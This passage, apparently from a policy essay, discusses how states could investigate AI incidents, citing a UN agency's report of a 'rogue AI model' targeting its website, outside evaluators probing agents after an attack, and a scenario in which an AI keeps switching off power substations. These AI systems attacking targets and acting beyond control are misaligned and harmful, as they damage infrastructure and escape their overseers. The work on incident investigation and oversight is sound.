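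The UN has had to depend on a developer's account of an AI incident. In September 2026 its trade agency disclosed that OpenAI had told it of a "rogue AI model" targeting its statistics website. *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (Arete News, 2026) reports that the model targeted the site more than 16,000 times between April and June without compromising confidential information. The agency called for mandatory reporting.

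Governments have since endorsed cooperation in general terms. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl on 10 November, states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of advanced AI alone. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to create a multilateral framework within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Xinhua's report on his request, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), does not mention who would investigate an incident.

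National AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could do part of the investigation because they have the skills to match a model and repeat its behaviour. But The Future Society notes that their access to companies is often voluntary and they have no enforcement powers. State A's institute also belongs to the government under suspicion. The results would be more convincing if the institutes of State A, State C and a neutral country ran the same tests separately and published their results together.

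Outside evaluators could also investigate, as METR did when it examined the motives of OpenAI's agents within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator could check the company's logs quickly, but State C might distrust one that was based in State A or relied on the company's permission. Neither institutes nor evaluators could determine whether State A's generals gave an order. A joint commission like the one in 1904 could use their technical findings and question officials from both sides. But both governments would have to agree to it. Pakistan demanded a joint inquiry into India's stray missile in 2022, and India never accepted.

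### Could a finding arrive in time?

Governments often act before an inquiry reports. On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned two Russians in the English city of Salisbury. The British government told parliament eight days later that Russia had developed the poison, and by 27 March it had persuaded 20 partners to start expelling more than 100 Russian diplomats. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) published its summary on 12 April, confirming which poison it was but not who had used it. Shany and Schmitt conclude that the government could already identify the poison and wanted the OPCW to make Britain's accusation more credible.

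Whether State C should wait also depends on how reliable the finding would be. In the earlier example, State C thought there was a 0.6 probability that State A was guilty. Cooperating with a guilty State A would mean a loss of 90, and mobilising against an innocent one would mean a loss of 60. Without more evidence, State C's better choice was to mobilise, with an expected loss of 24. Suppose investigators offer a quick finding, and State C will cooperate if it clears State A and mobilise if it does not.

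| Quality of the finding | Chance of clearing an innocent State A | Chance of clearing a guilty State A | Expected loss | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.8 | 0.3 | 21 | 3 |
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.1 | 7.8 | 16.2 |

With the strong finding, State C would trust a guilty State A with probability 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06, which adds 5.4 to the expected loss. It would accuse an innocent State A with probability 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.04, which adds 2.4. If each day of waiting adds 4 to the expected loss, State C should wait up to four days for the strong finding but not even one day for the weak one.

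Investigators could conceivably reach a strong finding within four days if the company has already deposited its hashes, State B preserves the machines at once, and access to everyone's records has been agreed. Governments could request that access through an incident channel like the one the United States and China have planned. Without these preparations, negotiations over who may see the evidence could easily take longer than the blackout.

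An inquiry can still help before it reports its findings, because agreeing to one gives leaders a reason to wait, as Martens had hoped. In 1904 the Russian fleet left some officers behind to testify and sailed on to Asia, and Britain did not attack it. But the shooting in the North Sea had already stopped. If the AI were still switching off substations, State C's leaders could hardly defend waiting for an inquiry unless State A's engineers were also helping to stop the AI.
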